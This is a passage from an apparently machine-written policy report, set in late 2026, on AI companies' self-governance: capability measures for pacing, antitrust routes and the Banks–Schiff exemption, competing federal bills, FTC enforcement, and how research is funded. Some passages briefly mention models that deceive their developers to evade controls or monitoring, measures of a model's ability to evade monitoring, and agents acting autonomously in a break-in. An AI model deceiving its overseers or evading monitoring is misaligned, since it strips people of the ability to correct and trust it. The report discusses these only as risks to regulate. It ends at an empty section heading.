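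Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists three drawbacks he found in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or evaluate a model. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to add abilities.

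Figures for four OpenAI models show how much loss can miss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so they can compare trends but not the numbers. A common limit would need a common test, preferably run by an outside party. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. oaoage adds that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

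An agreement could also limit the resources that go into development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how a company divides its computing power, along with AI's share of the research and how well people oversee the agents. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a way to track computing power in which companies would log who ran each job on their chips, on which model and for how many hours, then publish the share of computing power used to improve capabilities. In their example, that share is 66 per cent without pacing and 20 per cent with it.

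Dean and Larsen find the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to exploit loopholes, for instance by labelling a capability experiment as safety research. They argue that more robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That would be enough to detect a company that claimed 20 per cent and spent 66 per cent, but a smaller breach could go unnoticed.

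Limits on the size of single training runs look less promising. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on an AI forum, calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller cluster outside the scheme could produce a powerful model. Logging a company's total computing use avoids part of the problem, but only for participating companies.

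Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that evaluators had found most informative about its research speed, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Competitors that exchanged such figures directly would also risk antitrust action, since the figures reveal their plans. An outside evaluator would reduce both problems by collecting the data and reporting only whether each company stayed within the limit.

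### Routes to legal protection

Companies already have several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture face single rather than triple damages. Standards organisations with open and balanced procedures can get similar protection, but their member companies cannot. SAFA might therefore qualify without its founders being protected. An article in Just Security describes the notification process as a poor fit for urgent security work, in which researchers need to call a rival the same day, without a formal contract.

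A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would suit a standards body that takes months to set up, but not an emergency. The letter does not stop customers or rivals from suing. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could give broader guidance, but in late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

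Government direction protects companies from antitrust liability only if it takes the right legal form. Encouragement from officials is not a defence, so the White House's demand that developers agree on standards gave them no immunity. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would give them a defence, provided that the government sponsored the agreement and the attorney general found that there was no less restrictive way to achieve its purpose. In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that state governments can also authorise coordination. Federal antitrust law generally exempts private conduct under a clear state policy, but only if the state actively supervises it. The state would therefore need officials who could judge the companies' decisions, and few states have them.

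### The Banks and Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a special exemption on 23 July 2026. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the text goes much further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let companies share information about six kinds of risk and also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI because of them. The six are:

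- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by a hostile state such as China, where this seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
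- unauthorised access to AI that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile state.

The fifth category would cover much of what Amodei wants to slow. An agreement to slow down in order to save jobs would get no protection.

Suppose three developers want to hold back models that can break into power grids. Before they start, they must write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not have to wait for approval. If someone sues them, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. Even if they prove this, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a delay that is likely to increase the risks overall.

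Just Security concludes that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but the bill has some gaps. It states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but does not repeat this for agreements to delay. A price-fixing deal would still fail the test of purpose, but companies that boycotted a careless rival could argue that safety was their only aim. The bill also requires no end date, and the government would have to keep the notices from the public.

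PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* records that the Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee. At the end of August the bill tracker PolicyRisk listed Banks as the only co-sponsor and showed no roll-call votes. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version, which had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*. Congress had not enacted the exemption by early December. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

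The sponsors have a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that competition law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and 20 months later Congress put that protection into law. But the 2015 law covers the exchange of information and assistance and does not let competitors agree to hold back products.

### The cryptography statement

A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 offers a small example of coordinated restraint (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

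The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both also promised to move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which do not have these weaknesses, by mid-2027. They had previously planned to take several years.

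They did not promise to stop the research, although the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause it. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They set no date for publishing their methods and arranged no outside check on the restrictions, and no other developer signed.

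*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls the joint statement rare. The statement shows that two fierce competitors can act together on a danger without a new exemption, at least when the government is closely involved. But they held back information, and neither had to withdraw a product or fall behind its rivals, so the episode is little evidence of whether they could agree to slow development.

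### Safety agreement or cartel

Slower development could be profitable for the leading companies even if AI posed no danger. Suppose three developers each spend $20 billion a year on better models, mainly to keep up with one another. If all three agreed to cut this to $10 billion, each might keep its customers and save $10 billion a year. So their willingness to sign such an agreement would not prove that the danger was real or that the limit was right. Hovenkamp expects profit-seeking competitors to choose the amount of innovation that earns them the most, which would almost certainly be much less than the public needs.

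Critics apply this argument to Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei proposed slowing the race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

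Supporters of coordination reply that courts and agencies can tell a narrow, supervised agreement from a cartel. A genuine safety agreement names a specific danger and ends when the companies have dealt with it, whereas a cartel's members want the restraint to last. Pachocki's limits are temporary in this sense, because a company could cross each one after reaching a safety milestone. The use of the spare computing power also matters. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, 51 per cent of computing power goes to serving customers. If customers got more use of existing models, and at lower prices, the agreement would look much less like a cartel, which normally restricts supply and raises prices.

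Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information about threats and agreeing on tests, which are mostly lawful already. Guidance is a weak basis for an agreement to slow development, because a private plaintiff could still sue for triple damages.

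Such an agreement therefore needs a statute or formal government sponsorship, and a supervisor who can judge whether the delay is proportionate to the danger. The Banks and Schiff bill assigns that job to the Justice Department, whose antitrust lawyers can recognise a cartel but lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. It does not require a technical agency such as CAISI to review the companies' notices.

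## Self-governance alongside national law

The Banks and Schiff bill would make private agreements possible, while other proposals before Congress would have the government set safety rules itself or enforce the ones that companies write. Even the companies rarely argue for no law at all. According to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. People disagree about how much to leave to the industry and what should happen to a company that breaks its own rules.

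### The case for private rules

Developers know their models better than any outsider. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, used this argument to support the 2023 White House commitments, and expected officials to oversee AI better by working with the industry's experts. But outsiders with access can learn much of what developers know. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government might test their models faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. A company also can't determine how much danger other people should have to accept just from knowing how its model works.

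Private rules can change faster than statutes, as the Center for Data Innovation argued. Mark Zuckerberg's idea for the accord became a signed text within two weeks, while most of the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills in Congress, would take 18 months to come into effect. In remarks carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, warns against trying to write perfect rules and then freezing them. He prefers competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

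Law can be more flexible than this argument assumes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles AI medical devices that change after approval. The manufacturer and the agency agree in advance which changes the manufacturer can make without a new review. A legislature could treat frontier models similarly by putting the basic duty in a statute and letting an agency update the tests.

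A company can apply one policy in every country where it operates, which no national legislature can do. The Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse describes, are a recent example, since a British foundation drafted them and American developers accepted them. Governments are much further from a common rule, such as a treaty, although 21 countries and the European Union jointly called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, as Stan notes.

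Rost counts the global reach of company policies as a weakness, because a company applies the same policy everywhere, whatever people in each country would prefer. Private rules also apply only to the companies that join, and no Chinese developer signed the accord. Some laws do apply across borders, such as the EU's AI Act, which covers any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever that company is based.

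Private rules may also be the only ones available when a government cannot agree on a law or lacks the staff to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI "elusive", according to Duball. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but not reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. A law would also have to be enforced. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a federal test before release would restrain companies only as far as CAISI, the government's testing centre, could keep up with their releases. Rost notes that by early 2025, only three of the 27 EU member states had named both of the national authorities the AI Act requires.

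A government can fix a staff shortage by spending more, though, and a voluntary scheme needs the same scarce evaluators. California legislated despite the deadlock in Congress.

The last argument is that private practice can teach lawmakers what to require. Londoño's qualified welcome of the accord, in an October 2026 assessment for the Cato Institute, fits this view. But in August, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, he had objected that a voluntary and unpublished testing framework would not reassure anyone.

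Lawmakers have already taken one idea from the companies, the safety framework. Anthropic and its rivals were writing these frameworks before any law required them, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish them. The danger is that lawmakers copy only what companies find easy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill with controversial provisions on developers' liability, and the bills that followed focused on transparency. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and voted to bar the release of models that posed certain risks, but the version that became law dropped the ban.

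### The case against relying on them

The main economic objection to self-governance is that a company's mistakes harm other people. In remarks quoted by Duball, Alex Pascal argues that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing, and that the American public bears the consequences. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise stresses the need to make AI companies decide in the public interest. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

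Companies can argue that they have enough reason to be careful because an accident would hurt them too and courts can make them pay for the harm they cause. This argument holds for moderate accidents but not for one that would bankrupt the company.

Another objection is that the companies judge themselves. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, told a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026 that AI labs cannot mark their own homework. The companies have since given access to outside evaluators, some of whom can publish criticism without the company's approval. But a coalition of advocacy groups had already objected, in a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The terms of the evaluators' access in the following months supported this objection, since the companies decided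 which models and staff the evaluators could see.

Voluntary rules also leave out any developer that does not adopt them. Senator Adam Schiff, who wants independent monitors inside AI companies, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require them of every company. Developers of downloadable, open-weight models are a harder case. Once such a model is public, its developer can neither withdraw it nor see how people use it, and a promise by OpenAI or Google does not change that.

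National law also has trouble with downloadable models, because the United States cannot recall a Chinese model from computers around the world. Defenders of private schemes can add that dangerous capabilities usually appear first at a few leading companies. If those companies take precautions, everyone else has more time to prepare before a downloadable model has the same capabilities.

### Whether safety rules entrench the leading companies

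Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the largest developers of forming a cartel. Part of the worry behind that charge is the cost of compliance. If an audit programme cost every company $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a developer with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up with sales of $50 million. The large developer might welcome a rule requiring such audits even if it did little for safety.

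In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice says the audits and data-sharing in a draft federal law could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk.

This objection applies equally to law, since a statute can impose the same fixed cost. But in a private scheme, the incumbents choose the requirements themselves. A legislature is supposed to hear from their competitors and customers too, although large companies can afford more lobbyists.

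The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. California's frontier AI law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Thresholds like these protect start-ups but go out of date. According to Jared Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule that applied only to individual models above that limit would not cover most of a leading company's models from that year. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the rule applied to it.

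### Six tests of legitimate authority

Even a well-run private scheme faces the objection that nobody elected the people who write its rules. The coalition that wrote to the Senate, which included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. Legislatures let private bodies write technical rules and remain responsible for the result, which answers the objection for a body such as FINRA. But no legislature gave the people who wrote the accord or the founders of SAFA any such task.

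Rost tests this objection more systematically in a paper from April 2026. Rost turns six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory into questions, applies them to six existing arrangements, and rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. One of these arrangements is voluntary commitments, which comprise the 2023 White House pledges, the Seoul pledge and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table compares them with two of the other arrangements.

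| Requirement | Question | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | FDA rules for AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected reasonably accept the public reasons for decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Must those in charge disclose what they do, explain it and face consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
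| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the right level, local or central? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does oversight survive if one part of it fails? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

The voluntary commitments did worst of the six. Rost's evidence includes Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety policy, which no outside body could object to or demand reasons for. Rost rated the commitments "strained" on corrigibility because companies have sometimes delayed or restricted their own models, but concedes that another reviewer could fairly have chosen "failing".

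The ratings are the judgement of one person, who also designed the test. Since April the companies have let in embedded evaluators and promised outside audits, so a new review might raise the accountability rating to "strained". A higher rating is unlikely, because the evaluators cannot impose consequences. The six questions also concern whether power is justified, so an arrangement could score well on all of them without preventing any accidents.

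Public rules also fall short, since none of the six arrangements was at least adequate on every requirement. The EU's AI Act has the best democratic credentials of the six, but it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves and leaves much of the detail to unelected standards organisations. A law that leaves difficult decisions to industry can therefore reproduce some of the faults of self-governance.

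### Four ways to combine private rules and law

The simplest way to combine self-governance with national law is a stopgap, in which companies follow voluntary rules until a legislature acts. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation. Its signatories have December and January deadlines but face no penalty for missing them. A stopgap is meant to be replaced, but Duball adds that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The 2023 pledges had the same weakness, because they were to last until regulations arrived and none were scheduled. An expiry date would force companies and lawmakers to revisit the rules even if no accident had happened.

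A second method lets companies use a code as evidence that they are obeying the law. The EU does this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code sets out in more detail how to do so. A developer that signs the code can point to it when regulators ask how it complies, while one that refuses has to show compliance by other adequate means.

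OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Independent experts drafted the text with comments from companies and others, so it is not purely an industry product. However, Rost cites criticism that the process gave companies better access than civil society groups. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

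Under the third arrangement, companies write the rules and a public authority enforces them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a mild version. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

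SB 53 turns a voluntary framework into a legal duty, but the company still decides what the framework requires. No official has to approve it, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. This could be offset by a clause requiring the framework to describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If SAFA published a demanding test, large developers would have to address it in documents that the state can enforce, even though SAFA has no legal power.

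The size of the penalties also matters. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of sales. In the earlier example, a company gained $200 million a year by skipping a safety measure that cost $300 million and gave it $100 million of protection. With an even chance of being caught, the penalty had to reach $400 million to cancel that gain. California could approach that sum only by proving hundreds of violations. European regulators could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million for a single case.

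Liability is the fourth method. A court deciding whether a developer was careless can compare its conduct with what the industry considers good practice. Falling below a private standard is then evidence of negligence, even against a company that never accepted the standard. But courts do not have to accept an industry's standard as sufficient, so a group of AI companies could not protect itself simply by agreeing on a low one. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most tug owners did not supply radios.

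The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give other rules consequences, as long as companies that comply with those rules get no blanket exemption. It also calls liability the hardest part to define. Lawyers would have to show that a particular model caused the harm, and the developer, the business using the model and the person giving it instructions might each blame the others.

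### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they leave to private organisations. Anthropic has its own draft, which Politico made public on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the company had been circulating the text in Congress.

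| Proposal | What it leaves to industry or private evaluators | What the government would do | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Most of the content of safety rules; testing by private verification organisations | Run the evaluation system and block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Testing by private verification organisations | Approve each advanced model before release | Stronger state laws survive |
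| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Development within limits the government sets | Set standards, place its own evaluators inside companies and block releases | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by organisations that need no licence | Block a model only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The SAFE AI Act would leave companies the least discretion. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which none of the voluntary schemes guarantees. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders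 almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months, and until then companies would still work mainly under their own rules.

Anthropic's draft is closer to self-governance. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Requiring proof in court of an imminent catastrophe would protect developers from arbitrary orders, like the sudden restrictions on Anthropic's own models in June. The standard would also be hard to meet in time, because most disputes are about whether ambiguous test results show any danger at all. Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough".

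Supporters of federal regulation disagree more about preemption, the override of state law by federal law, than about any question of testing. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, supports a federal framework only if it replaces state rules, because he considers different requirements in different states costly and confusing. Companies would then have one set of duties instead of as many as fifty. Opponents of preemption argue that a weak federal law could wipe out stronger existing state protections. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked Congress to set minimum requirements and let states add to them.

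The bills have moved much closer to the coalition's position. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state law made it harmful overall.

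The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the California and New York laws. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader in one way, because it could include events that harmed nobody. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. Overriding the state laws would therefore have removed a duty to report this deception, one of the most worrying kinds of model behaviour.

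After seven weeks of comments, Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the override of state laws and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Capitol Releases. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, said that version would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. A later revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

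The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy praises it for leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards. It is still a discussion draft. Any bill that does not pass before 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, though the president may still veto it.

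### How a promise can become enforceable

Regulators can hold a company to a voluntary promise without any new AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer tells customers that an outside auditor tests every model before release, then sells one that no auditor has tested, it may have broken the law, even though it was free not to make the promise.

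Facebook, for example, settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2012 it came under a formal order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Deception law usually does not allow the FTC to fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the large penalty came only after a second failure.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law. The inquiry partly fills a gap in the government's approach to the accord.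 Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

Deception law works best on specific promises to customers. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false, and a subscriber who uses a chatbot to write letters may never have relied on a policy about biological weapons. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising little. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and forbidding false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

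Lawsuits over harm do not depend on a company having made a promise. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the separate class action described by Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by pointing out that its agents acted autonomously.

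Voluntary documents could still matter in such cases. A safety framework that lists hacking among the dangers to test for is evidence that the developer foresaw the risk. Internal warnings can be even more damaging. Emails reported by the New York Times indicate that OpenAI's executives wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without enhanced security checks. But the company's lawyers can also cite a detailed framework as proof of care.

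If a court ruled against OpenAI, every developer, including those that signed no pledge, would learn something about the precautions courts expect. Investors may ask about these precautions before judges do. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that sells shares can be sued over misleading statements in its prospectus.

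### Does self-regulation delay law?

Critics fear that companies' promises reduce the pressure on legislators to act. Schiff points to social media, where in his view Congress left companies to regulate themselves and failed to protect the public. The example shows that a legislature can stay inactive for years while companies write their own rules, but not that those rules caused the inactivity, because Congress might have been just as divided without them.

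Video games provide a clearer case of an industry preventing a law by regulating itself. In 1994, two senators introduced a bill to create a federal body that would oversee age ratings for violent games. The industry set up its own ratings board the same year, and Congress never passed the bill. The outcome was not necessarily bad, since parents got a rating system without a new agency. But rating a finished game is much easier than finding out whether an AI model is dangerous.

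In the chemical industry, however, self-regulation did not prevent stricter law. American companies adopted the Responsible Care program in 1989, and Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The pledges AI companies made in 2023 did not prevent legislation either. California and New York have since passed frontier AI laws, using the companies' safety frameworks as a starting point.

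Too little time has passed since the accord to settle the matter, but events so far offer little support for the simple version of the claim. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline 51 days after the signing, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider these the strongest and most comprehensive bills so far. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act while it discussed a private standards body with Google and Anthropic. A company that wanted private rules only as a substitute for law would have had no reason to support a bill, though it might prefer a mild one to whatever came next.

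All of this followed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted companies to make promises and legislators to propose bills at the same time. Nobody can tell from the dates whether Congress would have moved faster without the accord. The delay to the Great American AI Act had a different cause, since much of the opposition was to its treatment of state law.

The White House offers the most plausible case of promises replacing regulation. After its draft executive order for a standards body stalled, the administration could announce the accord in place of a regulator. Duball's account of the signing begins with the news that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But the order may already have lacked support, so the accord did not necessarily stop it.

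## Who funds research on self-governance, and on what terms

Research could narrow the dispute over self-governance by providing better evidence, for instance on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Philanthropists fund much of the independent research on the risks of frontier AI. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

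### What the largest funder asked for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, is the clearest public statement of what a large funder wants. It named six subject areas and sought work that could make a global catastrophe less likely, whether caused by people misusing AI or losing control of it. The questions in the last column of the table illustrate how each area relates to self-governance and do not come from the funder.

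| Subject area | What the funder wanted | A question about self-governance |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Technical tools for governing AI, such as model tests and security standards | Can an auditor check a model without seeing its weights? |
| Policy development | Government policies detailed enough to debate and carry out | Which parts of a safety framework should a law require? |
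| Frontier company policy | Practices that reduce risk at the companies themselves | Do companies follow their own safety frameworks? |
| International AI governance | Ways for the most important states to cooperate | Would other countries trust an American standards body? |
| Law | Legal frameworks, and questions such as liability and antitrust | When may competitors agree to delay a release? |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | A clearer picture of how dangers could arise, and how soon | Which dangers would a voluntary scheme miss? |

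Frontier company policy is the area closest to self-governance. It covers practices that companies "could volunteer or be required to implement", such as model tests, if-then commitments, incident reporting and outside audits. Researchers therefore do not have to decide in advance whether voluntary rules are enough. They could design an incident report that companies adopt by choice and a regulator later makes compulsory. The funder's examples of useful research also include arguing that a policy would be "unfeasible or unwise", so an applicant could set out to show that a popular proposal would not work.

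The focus on catastrophe excluded much other research. For example, a study of whether companies label AI-generated pictures, as they promised the White House in 2023, would probably not have qualified. Research funded this way will tend to reveal more about safeguards against biological weapons than about privacy or discrimination, although companies write their own rules on those subjects too.

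The funder offered money for research, training programmes, the general running of established organisations, and other projects, with a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments as one of its examples. Its possible research topics included historical studies of dangerous technologies and comparisons with organisations that run hazardous operations reliably, so a study of the nuclear operators' institute would have fitted well.

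### From a one-hour form to a grant

Anyone could apply, including people at companies. An application went through three stages:

1. The applicant filled in an expression of interest, a short form that the funder thought should take no more than an hour. The funder aimed to answer within three weeks.
2. If the idea looked promising, the applicant wrote a full proposal, which the funder expected to take two to six hours. It again aimed to answer within three weeks.
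3. In a grant investigation, a member of staff discussed the plan with the applicant, who could still change it, and they settled the budget.

With the applicant's permission, the funder could also share the proposal with more than 20 other philanthropists. An earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, estimated that these donors would together give more than $50 million to such work in 2024, but noted that they did not act on most of the funder's recommendations.

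Staff judged applications by six criteria. To illustrate them, suppose three university researchers want to audit whether four developers follow their own safety frameworks. The researchers would compare each framework with the company's internal records, interview employees and publish the results. They ask for $450,000 a year for two years.

The funder first looks for a theory of change, a believable account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely. Publishing a report is not enough. For example, the researchers could argue that California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so evidence that a company had skipped a test would be useful to the state's attorney general as well as to the company's board.

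The next criterion was the applicants' track record. A team with experience auditing hospital safety and an adviser who had tested frontier models would look stronger than a team with only one of the two. The funder was open to newcomers with a well-defined project, but generally preferred people who worked with an established institution.

Researchers show strategic judgement in what they choose to examine. For example, they might spend most of their time checking whether the company ran its biological tests before staff used a model, and very little checking whether each document had the right date. The funder also wanted applicants to explain their reasoning openly and to give more weight to larger problems.

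These three criteria mattered most for the expression of interest. In the full review, staff looked at the other three as well.

Under project risks, the researchers have to explain what could go wrong. Most obviously, the companies could refuse to open their records, so the team could obtain written agreement from two of them before the grant begins and use only public documents for the other two. A company might also advertise a narrow, favourable finding as approval of all its safety work. The team should concentrate on likely and serious risks, because the funder did not want a list of every possible mishap.

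The budget comes to $225,000 for each company audited. In judging cost-effectiveness, the funder also counted the time the project would take from company employees. If each audit took 300 hours of their time, the project would use 1,200 hours that some of them might otherwise spend on safety. The researchers could reduce this by asking for existing records before requesting interviews.

The last criterion is scale. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so $450,000 fits. If the early audits went well, the funder could renew the grant, possibly for a larger amount, or add money before it ended. A $90,000 pilot would have been too small, and the researchers would have done better to try other funders first.

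### How the funder works now

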